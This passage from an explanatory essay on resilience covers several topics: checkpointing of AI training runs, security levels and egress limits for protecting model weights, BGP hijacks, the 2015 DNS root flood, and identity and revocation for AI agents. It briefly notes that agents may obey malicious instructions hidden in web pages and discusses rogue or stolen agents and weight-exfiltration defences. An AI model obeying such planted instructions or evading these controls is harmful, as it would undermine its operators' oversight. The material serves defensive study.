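The low priority given to accountability also had lasting effects. A router that keeps no record of past packets cannot easily identify which packets belong together, so operators struggled to measure and manage use. Clark suggested a compromise called "soft state", in which routers would store information about each flow of packets and hosts would regularly send messages restating the service they needed. A router could then lose this information in a crash without permanently disrupting service.

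### Conversations and training runs in AI systems

A conversation with an AI model can work in much the same way. Some services require the user's software to send the whole conversation with every request. The server may keep intermediate results to save time on the next request, but if it fails, another server with the same model can recompute them from the conversation. Those results are soft state in Clark's sense. The drawback is also the same, since the server has to trust the user's machine for an accurate record of the conversation.

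A training run is harder to protect. Thousands of chips each hold part of the model and adjust it repeatedly. The state includes the current weights, running averages that the training method keeps for each weight, and the position reached in the training data. A common arrangement uses 12 bytes per weight, four for a precise copy of the weight and four for each of two averages, so a model with a trillion weights has 12 terabytes of state. In most large runs, the chips must combine their results before the next step, so one failed chip can stop all the others. With fate-sharing alone, the run would end at the first serious failure.

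Engineers therefore use checkpoints, which are saved copies of the state. After a failure, they replace the faulty machine, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since. This is replication, which Clark's design avoided. Engineers must also decide how often to save.

Let *s* be the time lost in saving a checkpoint, *T* the time between checkpoints and *M* the average time between failures. Saving takes up a share *s*/*T* of the run. A failure wastes half an interval on average, which adds a share *T*/2*M*. The total is smallest when

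*T* = √(2*sM*),

and the share of time lost is then √(2*s*/*M*).

Suppose each chip fails independently once in four years on average. A run on 10,000 chips then has a failure about every three and a half hours. If saving the run's state takes one minute, it is best to save about every 20 minutes, and the run loses about 10% of its time, not counting restarts. With 40,000 chips, the loss doubles to about 20%. Engineers can reduce this loss by copying the state quickly into spare memory and writing it to disk in the background. If each save pauses the chips for only five seconds, the loss on 10,000 chips falls to about 3%.

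A checkpoint also has to be stored where an accident that interrupts training will not destroy it too. A copy in the next rack protects against a faulty chip but not against a fire in the building. A copy at another site protects against the fire, but it also gives thieves another place to steal the weights, which late in a run are almost as valuable as the finished model.

### How copying protects a model and exposes it

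A finished model is a file that must be available to its users and secret from everyone else. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put the size of leading models at terabytes and cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who obtains the weights therefore avoids most of the expense of building the model and can run it without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

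Suppose each copy of a model has a 10% chance of being destroyed and a 2% chance of being stolen over some period, and that all these risks are independent. With *n* copies, the chance of losing every copy is 0.1^*n*, and the chance that a thief takes at least one is 1 − 0.98^*n*.

| Copies | Chance of losing all | Chance that at least one is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.0% |
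| 3 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 18.3% |

Each extra copy makes total loss less likely but theft more likely. The second copy reduces the chance of total loss by nine percentage points and adds about two points to the chance of theft. The fifth also adds nearly two points to the chance of theft, but it barely reduces the chance of total loss, which is already only 0.01% with four copies. The best number of copies is two if total loss and theft would be equally harmful, three if total loss would be ten times as harmful as theft, and one if theft would be ten times as harmful as total loss.

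Theft of model weights is also harder to repair than the loss of copies, because an owner with one surviving copy can make more but cannot recall a stolen one. RAND knew of at least one case in which someone had irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. Openly released weights avoid the conflict between keeping extra copies and preventing theft, because nobody is trying to keep them secret.

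In practice, the risks to each copy are neither equal nor independent. RAND warns that a single poorly protected copy can undo the protection of all the others. A shared cause, such as one power failure or one stolen password, raises the chance of total loss but lowers the chance of theft. If the five copies all survived or perished together, the chance of total loss would be 10% again. If a thief could take either all of them or none, the chance of theft would stay at 2%. Separate sites reduce the risk of total loss because every copy has to fail, but they don't reduce the risk of theft because a thief needs only one copy.

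Encryption eases the conflict for backups, because the owner can store encrypted copies in many places and guard only the key. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key into five parts so that any three restore it and any two reveal nothing. If each part has the same 10% risk of loss and 2% risk of theft as before, the chance of losing the key falls to about 0.9% and the chance that a thief assembles it falls to about 0.008%. But a model in use needs readable weights on the chips that run it, so every site that serves users still has weights worth stealing.

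### Security levels for model weights

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on a few monitored systems with controlled access |
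| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading states' agencies, in most of their standard operations | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

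Control of copies starts at SL2, because a company cannot protect copies it has lost track of. A speaker in *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, noted that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, but expected companies to increasingly confine them to data centres. At SL3, no more than 20 people may copy the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. Even at SL4, RAND allows copies at several protected sites, so long as each site meets the same requirements.

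Redundancy can protect secrecy if it consists of barriers instead of copies, because an attacker has to get past every barrier. As with Baran's spare links, the benefit depends on the barriers failing independently. RAND counts a barrier as independent only if its designers believe it would hold after all the others had failed, and testers have to examine each one separately.

At SL5, security takes strong priority over availability. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to diagnose a critical service fault. RAND also calls for keys that nobody can recover by other means, which seems to rule out the split key described above. Clark's first goal was to keep the service going, and his last was to record who used what. A site built to SL5 nearly reverses that order, since it keeps detailed records of access and accepts interruptions to keep the weights secret.

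The experts agreed on most of SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states in their top-priority operations. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or impractical. The levels therefore summarize informed opinion, and no record of tested systems supports the upper ones.

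In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not be reached with existing products. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a preliminary draft of what reaching it would require, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants leading AI companies to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. It starts with buildings, chips and staff vetting because companies cannot add these at short notice.

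The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. A company may have enclaves at several sites but may not connect them directly, and it must use encrypted physical media for any large transfer between them. The wider secure network can span several sites, with two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rules for enclaves might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A company that spread its training over many buildings to survive an attack could therefore be unable to comply with the draft.

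### Encrypted computation and limits on outgoing data

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage and in transit, but the computer has to decrypt the file to use it. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted data inside a sealed part of the hardware that even the machine's operator cannot read. In RAND's specification, the sealed part generates the encryption key, never releases it, and runs only approved code. That code decrypts the model's weights and outputs only the model's answers.

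If the chip that holds the key fails, the key is lost with it and that encrypted copy becomes unreadable. Hardware may also be designed to erase its secrets when it detects tampering. Clark could accept such losses because nobody else needed the lost information, but an AI company can accept them only if it has another usable copy.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for routine use on AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends on the host computer's main processor instead of the AI chip, and chip makers do not promise protection against physical attack. New features take years to design, so the draft urges AI companies to press their suppliers early.

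Because model weights are so large, limits on outgoing data can make them slow to steal. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. For SL4, RAND suggests that the hardware should limit each protected site's total output to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5% a year. At that rate, stealing the full weights would take 20 years. RAND advises planners to assume that a compressed version might be a tenth of the size or less, and stealing a version a tenth of the size would take two years.

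Such a limit is very tight for a public service. For a two-terabyte model, 5% a year is 100 gigabytes, or about 3,200 bytes a second. That is roughly 500 words of uncompressed English text, enough to send about 50 people ten words a second each. If compression shrank the text tenfold, the site could serve about 500 people. RAND reports heated debate over these limits. Some experts call them extremely useful, while others say they would severely harm legitimate use. These figures support the critics in the case of a service with millions of users, but they support the proponents in the case of a model that a company uses mainly for its own research, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind.

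Several measures can make a limit on outgoing data more practical. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model outside, which would write the full text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests two further safeguards, which are checking outputs for signs that they contain weights and letting a message out only in reply to an incoming request.

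A model's ordinary answers also reveal something about it, so limits on volume do not fully protect it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that all software access the weights through one narrow, monitored interface, and that use be limited if attempts to reconstruct the model become a practical threat.

### What laboratories had achieved by late 2026

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) stated that no company met SL3. Security had not improved much by December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, said neither was fully at that level.

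Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. An outside assessment can miss defences that a company keeps secret. But according to Faisal, Anthropic said in its August risk report that attacks by sophisticated insiders, and by states using previously unknown software flaws, were outside the scope of its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer meets that standard. The company's own account therefore supports the main finding, even if the exact rating is uncertain.

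Companies have put some of the proposed measures into practice. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes limits on the rate of outbound traffic and systems that can block suspicious transfers. The company expects the limits to become low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise deeply compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the model weights before anyone noticed. To set the limits, its staff also had to find out what data was leaving and why. The accompanying Anthropic report also describes a rule that two people must authorise sensitive actions, and says that the measures protect the weights against non-state attackers.

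In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI. Independent layers of security are meant to keep attackers who break into a company's systems from reaching its model weights. Still, the case suggests that companies should expect attackers to get past the outer layers, and that AI models can help small teams do so. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, calls for a national effort to reach SL5, partly on the grounds that AI will make less well-funded attackers more dangerous.

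Even a perfectly guarded file would leave some essential information exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how used to improve AI systems, and proposes five security levels for these too. This knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a company cannot lock it in one enclave. A fire at one data centre would probably not destroy it, but an employee could reveal some of it in a short conversation.

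## Routing and naming without a central controller

A computer that holds all the information about its own connections still needs help finding the machine at the other end. On the internet, the Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into a numerical address, and networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to learn which of their neighbours leads towards that address. Neither system has a central controller. Both depend on trust between strangers, as will any system that AI agents use to find and identify one another.

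### How routes spread from network to network

The internet had more than 77,600 separately run networks in March 2025, according to *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Each network has a number and holds one or more prefixes, which are blocks of consecutive addresses. An IPv4 address, the older kind, has 32 bits. The number after the slash in a prefix is how many leading bits its addresses share, so a /22 covers 2^10 (1,024) addresses and a /24 covers 256.

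Suppose network A holds a prefix that customers of network D want to reach.

1. A announces the prefix to its neighbours, B and C.
2. B puts its own number in front of A's and passes the announcement to D, which now has the path "B, A".
3. C does the same with its neighbour E, which passes the announcement on, so D also has the path "E, C, A".
4. D's routers choose by rules that its operator has set. Operators usually prefer a path through a paying customer to one they must pay for, and then the path that crosses fewer networks. Here the routers choose "B, A" and announce it to other neighbours.
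5. If the link between A and B breaks, B withdraws its announcement, and D's routers switch to "E, C, A".

No network needs a map of the whole internet, and networks can reroute around a failure without central direction. But D's operator cannot tell from the announcement whether A holds the prefix or whether C has a link to A, because BGP requires no proof of either. If two announcements overlap, routers follow the one for the smaller address block, regardless of who sent it.

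### How names become addresses, and how servers share one

A laptop that needs the address of www.example.org asks a resolver, a server run by an internet provider or a company such as Google. The resolver asks a root server, which replies with the addresses of the servers for .org. It then asks a .org server, which replies with the addresses of the servers for example.org, and asks one of those for the website's address. The resolver caches (keeps a copy of) each answer for as long as the name's owner allows. While it has the addresses of the .org servers, it can look up other names ending in .org without asking a root server.

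Unlike BGP, DNS is a hierarchy with a single root. Twelve independent organisations run the thirteen root services, lettered A to M, that answer queries, and they deliberately use different equipment. But all thirteen publish the same master data, so this diversity protects against a failed server but not an error in the data.

Most of the root letters use anycast, in which servers at many sites share one address. Each site announces the same prefix through BGP. Routers treat the announcements as paths to one place and send each user's queries to a site that is near in routing terms. The users whose queries reach a site are its catchment. If a site withdraws its announcement, its catchment moves to other sites without any change to the users' machines.

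BGP sometimes sends queries to a distant site when a closer one exists. *Anycast Performance in Context* (Liang, 2026) finds that this does little harm at the DNS root, because caching spreads the delay over many users, but that companies delivering web pages or video have to adjust their routes continually to avoid it.

### The attack on the root servers in 2015

A flood of queries struck the DNS root servers for 160 minutes on 30 November 2015 and for another hour the next day. It peaked at about 5 million queries a second at one of the lettered root services, more than 100 times the normal load. Moura, Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Anycast vs. DDoS*, reconstructed the event mainly from measurements by about 9,000 small devices that regularly query every root service. They could not establish a motive, and the root may not have been the intended target.

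The flood reached ten of the thirteen letters, which lost between 1% and 95% of their queries. B, which had a single site, fared worst, followed by H, which had a main site and a backup. J had 98 sites, and only a few of the devices lost contact with it. Letters with more sites generally had better service at their worst point (R² = 0.87), probably because more sites add capacity and separate some users from the attack traffic.

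Service varied just as much within a letter. E's Amsterdam site became unreachable, and K's London site became nearly unreachable. Most of the devices that left K's London and Frankfurt sites moved to K's Amsterdam site. That site stayed up, but its typical response time rose from about 30 milliseconds to one second on the first day and almost two seconds on the second day. Other devices kept using the London site and received only occasional replies.

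An overloaded site can withdraw its routes, which sends its users and attackers to other sites, or stay up and absorb the attack while its own users get worse service. Moura and colleagues use a small model to show when each is better. The model has two small sites with a capacity of one unit each and a large site with a capacity of ten. Two of the four user groups normally reach the first small site, and each of the other sites serves one group. Two equally strong attackers also reach the first site, each through the same internet provider as one of its user groups.

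| Strength of each attacker | Best response | Groups served | Groups served with no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | None needed | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Move one attacker, and the users who share its provider, to the second small site | 4 | 2 |
| 1 to 5 | Withdraw both small sites and let the large one take everything | 4 | 2 |
| 5 to 10 | Move one attacker, and the users who share its provider, to the large site | 3 | 2 |
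| Over 10 | Leave the routes alone | 2 | 2 |

The best response to an attack depends on facts the operator usually lacks. Once the attack exceeds a site's capacity, the operator cannot measure the attack's full size, and forged source addresses hide where it comes from. A wrong guess can overload healthy sites too, so Moura and colleagues consider absorbing the attack a good default.

Early reports mentioned no errors that ordinary users noticed. Moura and colleagues did not measure whether users saw errors, because their devices query each letter separately, while a real resolver tries another letter if one fails to answer. They believe the service held up because resolvers had cached the root's answers and could turn to other letters. On the first day, L, which the flood did not reach, received queries from about 13 times as many distinct addresses as usual, which supports the explanation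 that resolvers switched letters. A separate study, *Pinpointing Delay and Forwarding Anomalies Using Large-Scale Traceroute Measurements* (2016), also credits anycast with limiting the damage, and found no anomaly at some of K's sites.

The attack tested only part of the system, though, because two of the three letters with the most sites, D and L, received none of the flood. The highest estimate of its size was 35 to 40 gigabits per second across all the letters, whereas an attack on the 2016 Olympics website reached 540. There were also signs of common-cause failure, the loss of supposedly independent parts through one shared weakness. Two sites serving the Dutch domain, .nl, were near root servers and received almost no queries during either event, although nobody had attacked them. Other .nl servers took over their work.

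Companies that serve AI models can use anycast to spread users across many sites, but they would have less of the spare capacity and caching that helped protect the DNS root. One modest computer can handle a root letter's ordinary traffic, so operators can afford 10 to 100 times the capacity they normally need. AI chips are too expensive to keep that much in reserve. Resolvers can also reuse a cached answer for millions of people, but most questions to an AI model are different, and each needs a newly computed answer.

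### How Pakistan Telecom diverted YouTube's traffic

In February 2008, Pakistan's government ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did so by creating a false route to YouTube's addresses for its own users. It also mistakenly announced the route to the rest of the world.

*YouTube Hijacking*, a report by RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates addresses in Europe and the Middle East, gives the timeline. YouTube was announcing a /22. At 18:47 on 24 February, Pakistan Telecom announced a /24 inside it that contained the website's three addresses. Its upstream provider, PCCW Global, passed the announcement on, and the false route reached its full spread within two minutes. Routers preferred it because it covered a smaller block of addresses. Steven Bellovin's *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008) compares this to announcing one street instead of a whole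 city.

YouTube responded after 80 minutes, at 20:07, by announcing the same /24. The two announcements were equally specific, so routers with a shorter path to Pakistan continued to send traffic there. Eleven minutes later YouTube announced two /25s, which routers everywhere should have preferred. In RIPE NCC's records, however, these reached only 21 of its observation points, compared with 105 for the /24. The hijack ended at 21:01, when PCCW Global withdrew the routes that Pakistan Telecom had originated.

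BGP worked as designed throughout the incident. Routers found a path to the address block and delivered the packets, but the path led to the wrong place. No central authority could cancel the announcement, so stopping it depended on a commercial neighbour. PCCW Global could have prevented the incident by checking which prefixes its customer was entitled to announce. The danger was not new, and Bellovin recalls a well-known case from 1997 and a warning from the US National Academies in 1999. He worried less about governments, whose hijacks people notice quickly, than about vandals who break into a provider's routers.

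### Signed route origins

The main remedy is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a prefix publishes a signed statement of which network may originate it and how small a block that network may announce. Other operators download these statements and check announcements against them. An announcement is valid if it matches a statement, invalid if it conflicts with one, and unsigned if no statement covers it. Networks that check announcements generally drop invalid routes and accept the rest.

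If YouTube had signed an authorisation for its /22 and other networks had checked it, their routers would have dropped Pakistan Telecom's /24. Tight limits on prefix size make hijacks harder, but they also slow improvised repairs. If YouTube had authorised nothing smaller than a /22, those routers would have dropped its own emergency announcements too.

Adoption of signed route origins grew fast in 2026. According to APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, about 71% of IPv4 routes (774,585 of 1,089,146) were valid in early December (APNIC, 2026), up from 59% in late December 2025 (APNIC, *IPv4 Routing Table Report*, 2025). China accounts for much of the rise. The share of Chinese routes with signed origins went from 4% in April to 81% by July, according to *China Rolls out the ROAs* by Kentik, a company that monitors network traffic.

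A signature does nothing unless other networks check it. Chen and colleagues cite estimates of how many do, ranging from several hundred to just over three thousand. These include many large carriers, so an invalid route rarely reaches more than a third of the internet, according to Kentik. Partial checking also makes some hijacks harder to see. If a network that checks signatures drops a false route, its customers never learn that the route exists. But their traffic may later cross a network that doesn't check and has accepted the route, and end up with the hijacker. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of different combinations of victim, target and hijacker, the overall chance of such a hidden diversion was 14.1%. They stress that every one of these hijacks would also be possible if no network checked, so checking doesn't make them more likely to succeed.

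RPKI also covers only the origin of a route, not the path. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes two networks that in June falsely announced 13 prefixes belonging to Chinese carriers. From 19 July, they instead kept the carriers as the origin and inserted one of their own network numbers before it in the path. One day's records contained 1,294 China Mobile prefixes with forged paths. Origin checks cannot detect this because the stated origin is correct.

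The change of method came just as China was signing its routes. APNIC's *Beyond origin validation* (2026) argues that attackers turn to whatever nobody checks as hijacking a prefix becomes less rewarding. The timing fits that argument but does not prove a connection. The article describes another attack that needs no false origin. The holder of one large IPv6 block could split it into 524,288 smaller announcements, more than doubling a global table of about 219,000 entries.

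The record is mixed but favourable overall. ComNews' *CURATOR зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026) reports that a security company found 38.2% fewer networks carrying out hijacks in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, a drop the company attributes to RPKI. The company also counted 11 global route leaks, an unusually high number, in which networks pass routes on to neighbours that should not receive them. An RPKI extension called ASPA lets a network sign a list of its upstream providers, which should expose many forged paths and leaks. But only about 0.5% of networks had published such a list at the start of 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

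RPKI adds some of the accountability that BGP lacks, but also some centralisation. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) notes that all signatures start from the regional address registries, and that one program, Routinator, has a 72% share among the networks that check signatures. According to a presentation at APRICOT (2025), an Asia-Pacific operators' conference, an outage lasting several hours caused all of Taiwan's signed statements to expire. Traffic continued as normal because the routes became unsigned, and other networks still accepted them. But Kentik reports that a mistake in North Korea's signed statement took the whole country offline, because it made the country's routes invalid. The system therefore tolerates the loss of a registry much better than an error or abuse by one.

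### An internet that depends on names

Huston and Zhang argued in May 2026 that the internet now runs on names, although its designers built it to run on addresses. DNS arrived in 1983 as a convenience, to save people from memorising numbers. Routers did not use names, and a program that already had an address did not need DNS.

That changed as a few companies came to deliver most of the content. A content delivery network stores copies of a website in many locations and uses DNS to give each user the address of a suitable copy. Huston and Zhang trace the lookup for www.abc.net.au, the Australian public broadcaster. One alias redirects the lookup to Akamai, a content delivery company, a second redirects it to one of Akamai's server clusters, and the last step returns an address that expires after eight seconds. The name is now the stable identity of the service, and the address only gives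 its current location.

These short lifetimes remove one of the protections that saved the root in 2015. A resolver that has cached the location of .org can go for hours without querying the root, but one holding an address that expires in eight seconds must query again almost at once. If the servers that hold the answer are down, new visitors cannot find the website even though the site itself is working. Faults in naming systems have caused several large cloud outages in recent years.

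Naming also lacks a well-tested safeguard that routing has. A company can buy connections from two providers and announce its prefix through both, and BGP moves its traffic if one fails. It can hire two content delivery networks as well, but there is no standard way to switch a name between them, so each company builds its own. Both delivery networks may also depend on the same cloud for storage or logins without the customer knowing.

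Huston and Zhang acknowledge that they rely on documented incidents, and that nobody has measured the full extent of the dependence. They also say that separate systems secure addresses, DNS records and websites, but nothing secures the whole. Kentik's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, published a few months later in September 2026, supports this point. It describes an attack on Softaculous, whose software web hosting companies use. Browsers and update programs trust a website if it presents a certificate for its name. The companies that issue certificates often check that an applicant controls a name by sending a test request to the name's address, and whoever has hijacked the route to that address can answer it. The attacker obtained a genuine certificate for Softaculous this way and used it to send some of the company's customers a malicious update.

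### How AI agents could find and identify one another

An AI agent that books a trip may need to find an airline's agent, confirm that it acts for the airline, and learn quickly if the airline has shut it down. *Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025) considers whether to extend DNS and certificates for this, replace them with new registries, or combine the two.

The simplest extension gives each agent a name under the domain of the company that hosts it, such as agent1.example.com. This works now, and the host is answerable for what happens under its name. But outsiders learn only who the host is. Public records of domain ownership rarely help, because privacy law has led registrars to hide most of them and the information is mostly self-reported. Raskar and colleagues also point out that all the agents of one host go down together.

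More ambitious extensions would add fields describing an agent's abilities to DNS records, and let resolvers subscribe to changes instead of waiting for cached copies to expire. A change now reaches large providers in seconds, but some small ones may keep the old answer for about a day. These extensions could use the existing root, which has many operators and a long track record. They would also increase the dependence on names that worries Huston and Zhang.

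Among the new designs, decentralised identifiers go furthest towards removing central control. An agent's owner creates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the agent proves its identity by signing messages with the private one. No registry has to approve the identifier, so none can withdraw it or take it offline. But accountability is weak, because a signature shows that the same key-holder has returned without revealing who they are. A fraudster who ruins the reputation of one identifier can create a thousand new ones in a second.

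A shared registry, or agent index, could supply what is missing. Raskar and colleagues propose one that would hold each agent's identifier, abilities, trust information and audit logs. Their proposed AgentFacts record would tie the identifier to policy limits and to evidence of what software the agent is running. If the registry verified owners, a victim could use it to find out whom to pursue. But its operator could also cut off any agent in the world, by mistake or under pressure, and so could anyone who stole the registry's signing key. In a hybrid arrangement, agents would consult their company's private registry first, then public ones. A company could then keep working through a public outage, but an agent revoked in one registry might still look valid in another.

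| Proposal | Accountability | Central point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Names under a host's domain | The host answers for its agents; their owners may stay hidden | The host, for its own agents only |
| Extended DNS and certificates | Shows who controls a name, with fresher information | The DNS root and certificate issuers, as now |
| Decentralised identifiers | Shows only that the key is the same | None for identity, but a lost key may be unrecoverable |
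| Shared agent registry | Can name a verified owner and keep logs | The registry and its signing key |
| Private and public registries combined | Strong inside a company, uneven between companies | Smaller, at the cost of conflicting answers |

None of the five can guarantee good conduct. Signed origins stop one kind of false announcement but don't prevent forged paths. Similarly, an agent with a verified owner and approved software may still obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Identity helps people assign responsibility afterwards and stop the agent from doing further harm.

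### The cost of fast revocation

Stopping an agent means revoking its credentials, which Raskar and colleagues find is the weakest part of existing systems. Issuers can now create a certificate in seconds, but revocations spread slowly and software often fails to check for them.

One answer is to issue certificates that expire quickly and to stop renewing those of a rogue agent. A stolen agent that takes ten actions a second could take up to 864,000 before a one-day certificate expires, or up to 600 before a one-minute certificate does. But a billion agents renewing every minute would send about 17 million requests a second, more than three times the peak that one root letter received in the 2015 attack. Raskar and colleagues forecast that there may be trillions of agents, although many of them might never need public credentials.

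Short lifetimes also make the issuer a central point of failure. If an attack took it offline for 160 minutes, as long as the first flood in 2015, every certificate would expire within the first minute. Agents would then have to either refuse all other agents, which would stop the whole system, or accept expired certificates, which would let rogue agents continue. Networks in effect did the latter with Taiwan's routes. An attacker who held a stolen agent would therefore have a reason to attack the issuer too. A sensible compromise would let agents continue low-risk tasks, such as reading public timetables, on an expired certificate, but require a fresh one for payments.

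Several issuers could share the task. If an agent needed current approval from any three of five, the system would survive the loss of two, and an attacker would have to corrupt three to forge an identity. But the traffic would be several times greater, and the arrangement would protect nobody if all five issuers ran on the same cloud.

Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, also see a problem of timing, because robots, vehicles and medical devices may run for decades while AI models change within weeks. They want identity and security built in from the start, because the makers of early connected devices left security until later, and attackers hijacked insecure cameras and video recorders to build Mirai, a network used to attack other machines. But Morabito and Tatipamula also warn against fixing standards too early, because protocols become almost impossible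 to replace once everyone uses them.

The history of BGP supports both concerns. Eighteen years after the YouTube hijack, nearly three in ten IPv4 routes still have no signed origin, and few networks have published the information others need to check paths. Agent developers could reduce the conflict by agreeing early on the parts that are hardest to add later, such as how an agent proves its identity and how others learn of a revocation. They could leave descriptions of an agent's abilities open to change. They would also need a way to replace keys and issuers, since a hospital robot may outlast the company that vouched for it.

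## Shared providers, software and models

Five certificate issuers on the same cloud are vulnerable to common-cause failure, as are many larger systems. Baran's simulations and the percolation formulas both assume that failures are independent, so a network that does well in them can still stop everywhere at once because its nodes share a supplier or a flaw.

Howell (2025), in *Beyond infrastructure*, applies the standard formula to two network operators. If operator A is down a share *a* of the time and operator B a share *b*, both are down at once for a share

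*ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is zero if they are independent. Suppose each is down 1% of the time. With independent failures, both are down for about 53 minutes a year. A correlation of only 0.1 raises this to nine and a half hours. One shared cause behind a tenth of each operator's downtime is enough to produce that correlation, and adding more operators with the same weakness barely helps, because the shared cause would still stop all of them for almost nine hours a year.

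Companies have little reason to reduce this correlation. Howell points out that an operator may even prefer an outage that also hits its competitors, because its brand then suffers less by comparison.

### SQL Slammer

The SQL Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its spread from traffic that reached monitored networks.

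Slammer fitted into one packet of 404 bytes. Each infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to wait for a reply or a time-out at each address, and its infections doubled every 37 minutes. Slammer's doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, according to the same team's *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes.

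Slammer's spread slowed once its copies were competing for bandwidth, but it still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. About three minutes after it started, it was sending 55 million packets a second, enough to try every IPv4 address every 78 seconds if they were distributed evenly. Moore and colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses and believe the true number was higher.

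The worm carried no code meant to do damage, but its traffic clogged the links of infected sites and crashed some of their equipment. Airlines cancelled flights, and some of Bank of America's cash machines and an emergency call centre's data terminals stopped working. Most backbone operators appeared to stay stable, so the internet's redundant core largely kept carrying traffic, including the worm. A spare database server did not help a company if the spare had the same flaw and the worm could reach it.

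Many sites blocked the worm's packets within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. Jason Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls that the investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week to install the patch, and that the episode cost the bank millions of dollars.

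### The argument over software monocultures

Eight months after Slammer, seven security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that the underlying problem was uniformity. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002, and called this a monoculture, like a farm that grows a single crop. In their view, survival depends on both replication and diversity. Replication protects against random faults, but extra computers with the same vulnerability don't help against an attack that can reach them all.

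"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in any government or critical industry. It also called for Microsoft to publish its interfaces so that customers could switch more easily. The paper was published by a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft, though the association said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

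Critics replied that diversity multiplies the code defenders must secure. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) noted that staff who had watched for flaws in Windows would now have to do so for two systems. Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft, replying to Geer in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003), observed that airlines standardise their fleets to save money, even though one design defect could ground every aircraft.

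Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later accepted much of this criticism. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, which helps explain why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also argued that one system locked down by experts is safer than two run by people who know each less well, and that two systems add little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties South American farmers grow.

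Each side is partly right, as a calculation shows. Suppose that each operating system has a 10% chance each year of a flaw that lets attackers into every machine running it, and that flaws in different systems are independent.

| Outcome in one year | One system on all machines | Two systems, half the machines each |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get into every machine | 10% | 1% |
| Attackers get into exactly half | 0% | 18% |
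| Attackers get in somewhere | 10% | 19% |
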